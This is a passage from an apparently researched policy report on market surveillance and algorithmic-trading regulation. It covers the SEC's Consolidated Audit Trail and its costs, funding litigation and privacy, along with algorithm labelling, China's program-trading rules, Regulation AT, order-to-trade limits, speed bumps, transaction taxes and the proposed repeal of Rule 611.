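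The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail in May 2010, weeks after the flash crash. In July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run the system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, the database began operating in 2020, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024.

Even the finished CAT would show only part of the Flash Crash, because it does not cover futures. The mutual fund group's sale of 75,000 E-minis would be missing, and an investigator would still have to combine the share records with futures data from CME. The same gap helps a manipulator who distorts a share price to profit from a futures contract.

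### Why the system cost so much

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building it | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Cost of running it for a year | About $56 million | $249 million in the first 2025 budget, $156 million in the 2026 budget |
| Records or events a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Data stored | 29 petabytes | 820–830 petabytes projected for 2025 |

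Much of the growth came from options. When a share's price changes, market makers' programs may reprice hundreds of options on it at once. SEC staff counted 8.8 billion option quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the database's cloud costs were about $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, although the number of events rose by 41%. The cloud cost per event therefore fell by about 30%.

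The system's governance probably also added to its cost. The SEC decided what the system had to do, while the exchanges and FINRA had to build it and expected brokers to help pay. FINRA says that major decisions need 19 of 28 votes, that four exchange groups hold 21 of those votes, and that two groups can be enough to block a decision. FINRA oversees more than 40% of share trading but has one vote. It has an obvious interest in changing this arrangement, but its criticism is plausible. Eleven years after the first funding proposal, the exchanges and FINRA still had no permanent way to pay for the system.

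### The 2025 ruling on who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to split the costs for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA. But the plan also let exchanges and FINRA pass their share on to brokers, who could end up paying the full amount.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta vacated the funding order. Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, gave two main reasons. The SEC had said both exchanges and brokers must pay but had not justified letting exchanges avoid paying. It had also relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though construction costs had since reached nearly eight times the highest estimate.

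The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful. The SEC approved another funding model in March 2026, and the same two parties challenged it within days. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports them.

### Privacy

Critics object to the CAT's data collection as well as its cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls it one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. The American Securities Association warns of warrantless searches and attacks by foreign hackers. A single database of everyone's trades would be a valuable target, and most of the people in it have done nothing to attract an investigation.

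The SEC has responded by gradually removing personal details from the system. In 2020 it let the system operate without Social Security numbers, account numbers and dates of birth. In February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and years of birth for most Americans. In January 2026 it ended the remaining requirements to report customer information and ordered the deletion of names and addresses already collected. Regulators must now ask the broker who a customer number belongs to.

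This is a reasonable compromise for policing automated trading. An investigator can detect spoofing from the pattern of orders and ask for the firm's name later. It is more awkward in an insider-trading case, where the investigator may start with a takeover and want to know which friends of the company's executives bought shares. The numbers also do not guarantee anonymity. Someone who obtained the data and knew the time and size of a few of a person's trades might be able to find the rest.

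### The cuts of March 2026

On 27 March 2026 the SEC approved changes to the audit-trail database that the exchanges and FINRA expected to save $55–73 million a year. The database will keep most records for three years instead of six, and option market makers' quotes for only six months. It also no longer prepares a provisional set of linked orders each day. After a Monday crash, regulators used to receive linked records by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. Now they must request them, and can expect them by 9 p.m. on Wednesday if they ask early enough. The extra day will seldom matter to an investigation that takes months, but it could matter to officials deciding how to respond to a crash.

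Shorter storage is harder to defend because fraud cases can take a long time. In the first eleven months of 2025, only 2% of searches with one of the system's main tools concerned trades more than three years old, but the SEC acknowledges that regulators still need older data because the deadline for bringing a federal securities fraud case is generally five years. Athena's trades were already about five years old when the SEC announced its case. Investigators can copy records before the system deletes them, but only if they already suspect something.

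The alternative was to move older records to cheaper, slower storage until they were five years old. By the operators' own figures, deleting them saves only about $2 million a year more than moving them, or roughly 1% of the 2026 budget. Exchanges must generally keep their own records for five years, but brokers may discard many order records after three. An investigator looking into trading from four years ago might therefore find an order in the exchange's records but be unable to trace it back through the brokers that handled it.

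### The SEC's plan to run the system itself

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public how to reform the CAT and whether to replace it. Most of the large organisations that replied wanted the SEC to take over more of the work. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blamed the existing structure for cost overruns and insular decisions. Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel also supported funding from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

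On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613. A new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges, FINRA and brokers to report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. Money appropriated by Congress would replace the industry's fees. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. In August the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), had warned in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that a transition would probably last until late 2027.

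The best argument for the plan is that the SEC would pay for the data it demands. If storing another year of quotes cost $10 million, the agency would have to find that money in its own budget or explain the need to Congress. It would also no longer have to negotiate changes with 28 competing organisations.

FINRA expects public funding to be more stable, but Congress could reduce it in any year or close the database by refusing to pay for it. Public funding would not by itself make the system cheaper. If the SEC used the transaction fees it already charges on sales of securities, traders would still bear much of the cost.

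*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, although moving the database closer to the government might alarm privacy advocates and the association's president still described the CAT as "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC already has access to the data, so the proposal changes who is accountable for protecting it more than who can see it. Critics can fairly ask for stronger safeguards before the move, given a recent lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data.

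### Labels for algorithms in Europe

Rule 613 requires a record of the customer, the broker and the order's terms, but not of the particular program that sent the order. European rules do require a record of the program. A firm trading for itself must give one code for the person or algorithm that decided to trade and another for the person or algorithm that carried out the decision. The venue must keep the order, with these codes, for at least five years.

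Suppose a firm's strategy program decides to buy a share, and its execution program sends the orders. If those orders distort the price, a supervisor can see which programs were involved and ask the firm for those programs' test files. An American investigator would first have to ask the firm which of its programs was responsible.

The labels are only as accurate as the firm's list of algorithms, which ESMA's 2026 definitions were meant to improve. Retraining can also make a label misleading. Unless the firm treats each important change as a new version, a program can keep the same label for a year while nightly training changes how it trades.

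In 2025, India's regulator, SEBI, issued rules for algorithms offered to small investors. Exchanges give each algorithm an identifier, and a supplier whose customers cannot see the logic must register the algorithm again when that logic changes. The rule works well for a formula that a developer rewrites twice a year, but it is unclear whether each retraining of a neural network counts as a change in logic.

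Europe has no equivalent of the CAT's linked order histories. National regulators receive reports of completed trades, but must collect records of unfilled and cancelled orders from the venues that hold them. An investigator pursuing a spoofer on three venues may therefore need three sets of records, possibly from three countries.

More accurate clocks make those records easier to combine. The EU requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time. The SEC's November proposal would allow most business clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, 500 times the EU limit. Two brokers' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds. A program as fast as the one in Citigroup's 2021 loop could send 60 orders in that time, and the records might not reliably show which broker's orders came first.

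### Regulation Automated Trading

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which went further than any of these rules. It covered risk controls, testing and registration in futures markets. Principal trading firms with direct electronic access to futures exchanges would have had to register even if they had no customers. Registration would have subjected them to the CFTC's existing requirement that registered firms supervise their trading diligently.

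Firms would also have had to keep a repository of the source code used in live trading and of every change to it. The proposal treated this code as an ordinary business record, so staff of the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected it without a subpoena, which a firm could have challenged in court.

The CFTC wanted to be able to reconstruct what a program had done after a disruption. Trading firms and their allies raised several objections:

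- A trading program may be a firm's most valuable asset, and anyone who obtained the code could copy the strategy or trade against it.
- The government might not keep the code safe. Hackers had recently stolen records on more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office.
- Ordinary records show what a firm has done, whereas code also reveals what it plans to do.
- A firm would lose the chance to challenge a demand before handing anything over.
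- A firm that rents software may not have the supplier's code.

The serious objections about secrecy applied more to inspecting code than to storing it. The CFTC could have required firms to preserve their code and used a subpoena to see it. Its revised proposal of November 2016 moved in this direction by requiring either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners. Opponents noted that a special call still bypassed the courts.

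The revised proposal also limited the main duties to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The CFTC estimated that this reduced the number of firms covered from about 420 to 120. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, the leading critic of access to code, voted against the proposal. He became acting chairman two months later, and the proposal stalled.

### Principles for exchanges instead

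The CFTC withdrew Regulation Automated Trading in June 2020 and proposed its Electronic Trading Risk Principles on the same day. It adopted them that December. They require futures exchanges to:

1. have rules for their traders that are reasonably designed to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading;
2. apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders;
3. promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions, their causes and the remedy.

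The principles do not impose a new registration duty on trading firms or create a code repository. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented in June, arguing that they would require little beyond what exchanges already did. His criticism has some merit, because the CFTC thought exchanges were already managing most of these risks. Still, the principles give the agency a rule to enforce if an exchange lets its controls weaken.

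Exchanges are well placed to set limits for their own products, and can change those limits faster than a federal agency can change a rule. But they earn fees from the busiest traders, and each sees mainly the orders sent to it. If a program buys futures on one exchange to profit from a position on another, both exchanges may find nothing wrong. An exchange also cannot tell from the orders alone how the firm tested the program or who approved it.

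### What source code would show

Source code is very informative when a person has written the strategy into it. Coscia's programs contained the rule that cancelled his large orders as soon as part of one traded, so an expert could see how the decoys worked. Code is less informative about faults that lie outside it. A repository at Knight Capital could have contained the correct new version of its router while the eighth server was still running the old one.

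With a learning program, the code may describe how the program learns and say almost nothing about what it has learned. The benchmark example from the section on learned manipulation shows why. A burst of buying loses $100 in trading but adds $1,000 to the value of a separate contract. Suppose a firm trains two copies of the same code, but counts the contract in only one copy's score:

| | Score counts trading profit only | Score also counts the contract |
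|---|---|---|
| Learning code | Same | Same |
| Estimated value of the burst after training | −$100 | +$900 |
| What the program learns | To avoid the burst | To repeat it |

An inspector who read only the learning code would find no difference. The inspector would also need to know what the score included and see the table of estimates, which might be readable in a program this small. A neural network has millions of numbers instead of the table, and none is labelled with the strategy it helps produce, such as buying heavily before the benchmark is set.

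Even with access to the trained program, an inspector could not be sure of its effect, because that depends on other traders. The program that Cartea and colleagues modelled gains from spoofing only when others react to the balance of orders in the book. The inspector would have to run the program against different order books and guess how other firms' programs would respond, a problem that also limits simulation before release.

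More disclosure can also overwhelm the people who receive it. If 120 firms each ran 50 programs and changed each one weekly, they would produce 312,000 versions a year, far more than any regulator could read. Fletcher's doubts about transparency as a remedy for manipulation seem justified if transparency means routine inspection. Publishing the code would be worse, since other traders could use it to exploit the programs.

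Preserving the material for a later investigation is more practical. For each released version of a learning program, a firm would need to keep the code, trained settings, training data, scoring rule and limits, and the name of the person who approved the release. A regulator could then start from suspicious orders, such as large ones that almost never fill, and ask for the version that sent them. The firm could run that version on its own computers under supervision, so the regulator could test it without taking a copy.

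## Order limits, fees and deliberate delays

Testing, inspecting or stopping trading programs one by one takes a lot of work. A regulator can instead change which kinds of trading make money by limiting or charging for orders, taxing trades, or slowing all traders down. Regulators can use these measures without proving intent or seeing a program's code, but the measures also affect harmless programs.

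### Saudi Arabia's limit of 20 orders per trade

An order-to-trade ratio compares the number of messages a trader sends with the number of trades that result. Venues and regulators use it to discourage traders from routinely sending orders that rarely trade, whereas a firm's internal message limit is meant to catch a runaway program.

In September 2026, Saudi Arabia's Capital Market Authority proposed capping the ratio at 20 for algorithmic trading in each share on its main market. Under the proposal, described in Al-Eqtisadiah's *قيود جديدة على التداولات الخوارزمية* (2026), a changed order counts double:

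ratio = (new orders + cancellations + 2 × changes) ÷ trades

Suppose a program enters 100 orders in a day, changes them 150 times and cancels 80, and the other 20 trade. Each change counts twice, so the program's ratio is (100 + 80 + 300) ÷ 20, or 24, which breaks the limit. If changes counted once, the ratio would be 16.5.

It makes sense to count each change twice, because a change has the same effect as a cancellation and a new order. The honest market maker in the section on manipulation replaced its two quotes 49 times before one of them traded. Under this rule, its ratio is 199 whether it cancels and re-enters the quotes or changes them.

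The limit took effect on 1 November 2026, but firms have until 31 December to comply, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السوق المالية السعودية تشدد الالتزام بالأحكام والضوابط المنظمة للتداولات الخوارزمية* (2026). It applies separately to each registered trader and each security. Okaz's *«هيئة السوق»: 20 أمر تداول خوارزمي حداً أقصى لكل متداول يومياً* (2026) describes the limit as a ratio, although its headline gives a maximum of 20 orders a day, which would have ended most algorithmic trading. The proposal exempted shares with "very high" liquidity, and the final rule lists only the four classes below that. It is unclear from the October announcement whether changes still count double.

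The ratio of messages to trades is a poor test for manipulation. The spoofer in the earlier example entered one real order and three false ones, then cancelled the false ones. That is seven messages for one trade, well under the limit that the honest market maker exceeded tenfold. A program can also lower its ratio by making tiny trades. The program with a ratio of 24 could get below 20 with five extra trades of one share each.

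The limit will probably matter most in shares that seldom trade. A market maker that trades ten times in a day is allowed 200 message units, and each change to both its quotes uses four, so it can update its prices about 50 times, or once every six minutes in a five-hour session. If news arrives more often, the firm must quote a wider spread or withdraw. Al-Eqtisadiah rightly suggests judging the rule by spreads, the depth of the order book and the proportion of orders that trade, because a fall in orders would not by itself mean less liquidity.

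### What happened elsewhere

Germany's high-frequency trading act of 2013 required exchange members to keep an appropriate ratio of orders to trades in each instrument, measured over a month. The exchanges set the limits. The ratio's effect is hard to isolate because the act also introduced licensing, labels for algorithms and fees for excessive use of exchange systems.

Clearer evidence comes from India, where Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas studied two fees on high order-to-trade ratios. The first, which the National Stock Exchange introduced to save capacity on its systems, reduced the ratio and improved market quality. The second, which SEBI required in 2012 to restrain high-frequency trading, had no detectable effect on either. It probably failed because it exempted orders within 1% of the last price, where most fast traders place theirs.

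Findings from other countries also conflict. Friederich and Payne found that a 2012 Italian fee on members sending more than 100 orders per trade reduced the depth of the order book and made prices react more to each trade. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found no such damage from an Oslo fee that began at 70 orders per trade. The Oslo exchange did not count orders that stayed in the book for more than a second, so market makers who left their orders in place were less likely to be charged.

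Canada's regulator went further in 2012 by charging for every message, whatever the ratio. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that message traffic dropped sharply and spreads widened by about 9%. This is good evidence for the objection that message fees reduce liquidity, because the firms that cut back were largely those supplying it. In Aldridge's model of herding programs, paying market makers likewise works better than charging everyone a uniform fee.

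### China's rules for program trading

China combines reporting requirements with closer supervision of the busiest accounts and the threat of higher fees. Its rules took effect on a trial basis on 8 October 2024 and also cover foreign investors who use cross-border trading links, according to Zawya's *China publishes rules to regulate computer-driven program trading*. More detailed exchange rules followed on 7 July 2025.

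Before trading by program in China, an investor must report its account, capital, borrowing, strategy and software. The report must also include the maximum rate of orders and cancellations and the software's version and developer (Conventus Law, *China CSRC Issues the Administrative Rules for Program Trading*). Under the exchange rules, investors must report material changes within five trading days (Simmons & Simmons, *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*). The regulator therefore learns roughly what a program is for without receiving its code.

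An account that sends at least 300 messages in a second or 20,000 in a day counts as high-frequency and must report more. If it also trades abnormally, the exchange may impose strict measures and tell its broker to watch it more closely (Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025)). Because the thresholds apply to single accounts, a firm could send 50,000 messages a day through three accounts and stay below 20,000 in each. The exchanges can respond by classing other conduct as high-frequency trading. Futures traders use a much lower informal threshold of 20 orders in one second, at least 20 times in a day, according to Chambers' *CSRC Released the Provisions on Futures Program Trading*.

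The rules also let exchanges charge high-frequency traders more. The China Securities Regulatory Commission said in 2024 that it would study charges for message traffic and cancellations to raise costs "and thereby reduce trading speed" (Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024)). The exchanges promised to charge foreign and domestic firms alike, according to Caixin Global's *Stock Exchanges Pledge Equal Treatment for Chinese, Foreign High-Frequency Traders* (2024). But when Simmons & Simmons wrote its undated briefing, *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*, the exchanges had not yet published the fee scale a firm would need to calculate whether slowing down would save it money.

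On 6 June 2026 the commission's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to further refine the regulation of program trading. *China will enhance regulation of programme trading* (Yiu, 2026) quotes him on preventing people from "abusing the technology". Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026) reports a greater emphasis on fairness. Neither account of the speech mentions a new limit or fee.

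### The cost of the speed race

Some economists argue that regulators should worry less about the number of orders than about the reward for being first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim attribute this reward to continuous trading, in which an exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive.

Suppose a market maker is offering 200 shares at $10.01 when public news makes them worth $10.10. If ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same moment, the market maker tries to cancel while the other nine try to buy, so it has a one-in-ten chance of getting there first. It loses $18 if another firm buys the shares, so its expected loss is 90% of that, or $16.20, which it recovers by quoting wider spreads to everyone. The firms also spend heavily on faster connections, because a firm faster than the rest would win every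 time.

Budish and colleagues tested the idea on E-mini futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. As competition made trading firms faster between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical price gap between the futures and the fund fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting it hardly changed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. The researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records for 43 days in 2015, which also included failed attempts to buy or cancel. They found:

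- about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 share, most often lasting 5–10 millionths of a second;
- about 20% of trading volume taking place in races;
- six firms accounting for more than 80% of wins and losses;
- a cost to investors of about 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that ending races between high-speed traders would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets. The London figures are convincing because they draw on records that include the failed attempts of traders who lost races. The global figure is much rougher because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in one market to exchanges with different rules.

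### Auctions several times a second

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $10.10. A firm that was a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which would happen 0.1% of the time.

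Replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions would address the cause of the race for speed, but the idea has had little testing. Cboe's European exchange runs auctions that last up to 100 milliseconds, but only alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that switches to auctions on its own also risks losing customers who want to trade immediately, so it may be unable to switch even if every investor would gain from all exchanges doing so.

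### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short deliberate delay, and its effect depends on who has to wait.

| Exchange | Delay | Who waits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | 0.35 milliseconds | Everyone sending orders | SEC approved it in 2016 |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | 1–3 milliseconds, at random | Mainly traders taking an existing offer | Introduced in 2015 |
| Cboe EDGA, United States | 4 milliseconds | Traders taking an existing offer | SEC rejected it in 2020 |

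IEX delays orders by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay protects orders whose price IEX itself adjusts when prices move elsewhere, since the exchange's own computer does not wait. It doesn't help a market maker with an ordinary quote, because a cancellation is delayed as long as the order that would trade against the quote. Hu, an economist then at the SEC, found that trading costs fell somewhat after IEX became an exchange. That is reassuring about such a small delay but provides little evidence about longer ones.

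A delay that applies only to traders who take offers gives market makers time to withdraw or reprice outdated offers, which should narrow their spreads. But it also lets them withdraw offers before slower investors who have already decided to trade can accept them. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that Alpha's delay raised trading costs on other Canadian exchanges, where fast traders found it harder to avoid losses. Researchers at the Bank of Canada and the country's market regulator found no effect on costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so it is hard to attribute either result to the delay alone.

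### Transaction taxes in France and Italy

In August 2012, France began taxing purchases of large French companies' shares at 0.2%. At that rate, the tax on 200 shares at about $10 each would be about $4, enough to wipe out a market maker's $4 profit on the trade. To avoid this, France exempted market making and taxed only the shares a buyer still held at the end of the day. The tax therefore missed most high-frequency trading and fell on investors such as pension funds. A fund buying 50,000 shares at $10 would pay $1,000.

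Colliard and Hoffmann found that the French tax reduced trading and, with it, liquidity. They found no sign that the tax improved the market by driving out harmful traders, although ownership shifted towards longer-term investors.

France and Italy also taxed rapid cancellations. France charged 0.01% on orders that a firm changed or cancelled within half a second, once these exceeded 80% of its orders. The tax exempted market making and covered only firms operating in France, so it raised almost nothing. Italy's tax, introduced in 2013, charged 0.02% above a 60% threshold. Economists at the Bank of Italy found that spreads widened and volatility rose in the shares covered by the country's main transaction tax. The evidence that these taxes make markets steadier is poor, though they may be a reasonable way to raise money.

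### How the trade-through rule shaped fast trading

Rule 611 of the US SEC's Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005 and meant to protect investors, may have made the speed race worse. It requires venues to have procedures to prevent trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. If Exchange A offers 100 shares at $10.01 and Exchange B offers 5,000 at $10.02, a fund generally can't buy the 5,000 on B and ignore A's cheaper offer. It can buy on B with an "intermarket sweep order" if it simultaneously sends an order for the 100 shares on A.

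The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, and only if traders can reach it immediately. In 2016 the SEC decided that access could still count as immediate if the delay was too short to matter, which let IEX's quotes qualify for protection.

Because a new exchange's best price is protected from its first day, brokers in practice have to connect to it, directly or through someone else. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) counts 17 operating share exchanges, up from eight in 2005, not including Nasdaq, which was not yet an exchange. A Bank of America representative said adding an exchange costs the firm about $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year.

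More exchanges mean more places where a price can be briefly out of date. If the fund's order reaches A first, a fast trader may guess that a larger order is coming and cancel its offers on B or buy the shares available there before the fund's order arrives. Faster traders are better able to exploit these gaps and to keep others from exploiting them. The SEC now believes that its rule contributed to this "arms race" for speed.

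### The proposed repeal

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish both Rule 611 and the ban on quotes that match or cross another exchange's prices. The proposal was still pending in mid-September, when Basar (2026), in *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*, reported on calls to protect the national best bid and offer, the best displayed prices across all exchanges.

Supporters of repeal expect lower costs and better treatment of large orders. The fund could go straight to the 5,000 shares on B without alerting anyone on A, and would pay at most one dollar more for the 100 shares that were cheaper on A. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) notes that institutions have long complained about such leaks. Repeal would also make it easier for exchanges to experiment with batch auctions or longer delays, because they would have no protected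 status to lose, though the SEC would still have to approve their rules.

The rule has also done less to encourage investors to display their orders than the SEC hoped. At the median exchange, hidden orders rose from 16% of share volume in early 2015 to 30.7% in the second quarter of 2025.

Opponents reply that someone who displays the best price deserves to trade first. If others can ignore the 100 shares on A, their owner has less reason to display them. Brokers would still owe customers "best execution", a duty to seek the best terms reasonably available, but that standard is vaguer than a ban. In 2003, before the rule, nearly one in thirty trades that firms filled internally, mostly small investors' orders, apparently got a worse price than was available elsewhere. Today most such orders get better prices than the national best quote, but that would mean less if the quote itself got worse.

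The savings are uncertain too. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) points out that the SEC cites today's good connections between exchanges as a reason to drop the rule, although the rule helped create them. A Citadel Securities executive estimated that small stock and options venues cost the industry about $375 million a year, but doubted that repeal would save much of it. Firms have already built the connections and may have to keep using them to meet their duty of best execution.

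Repealing the trade-through rule would probably not end the speed race either. Aquilina and colleagues measured races within a single London exchange, and the UK has no trade-through rule. Those races arose from continuous trading, which the SEC's proposal would leave in place.

Two smaller reforms might affect the incentives more directly. Exchanges share the revenue from the combined American price feed, half for quotes and half for trades. Sidley reports a proposal to cap an exchange's quote revenue at five times its trade revenue, which would make it less profitable to display prices at which few people trade. The SEC has postponed the second reform, a rule allowing some shares to trade in half-cent steps, until November 2027. When a share's spread is stuck at one cent, nobody can offer a slightly better price, so traders compete to be first in the queue. A smaller step would let a slower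 trader get ahead by offering a better price.
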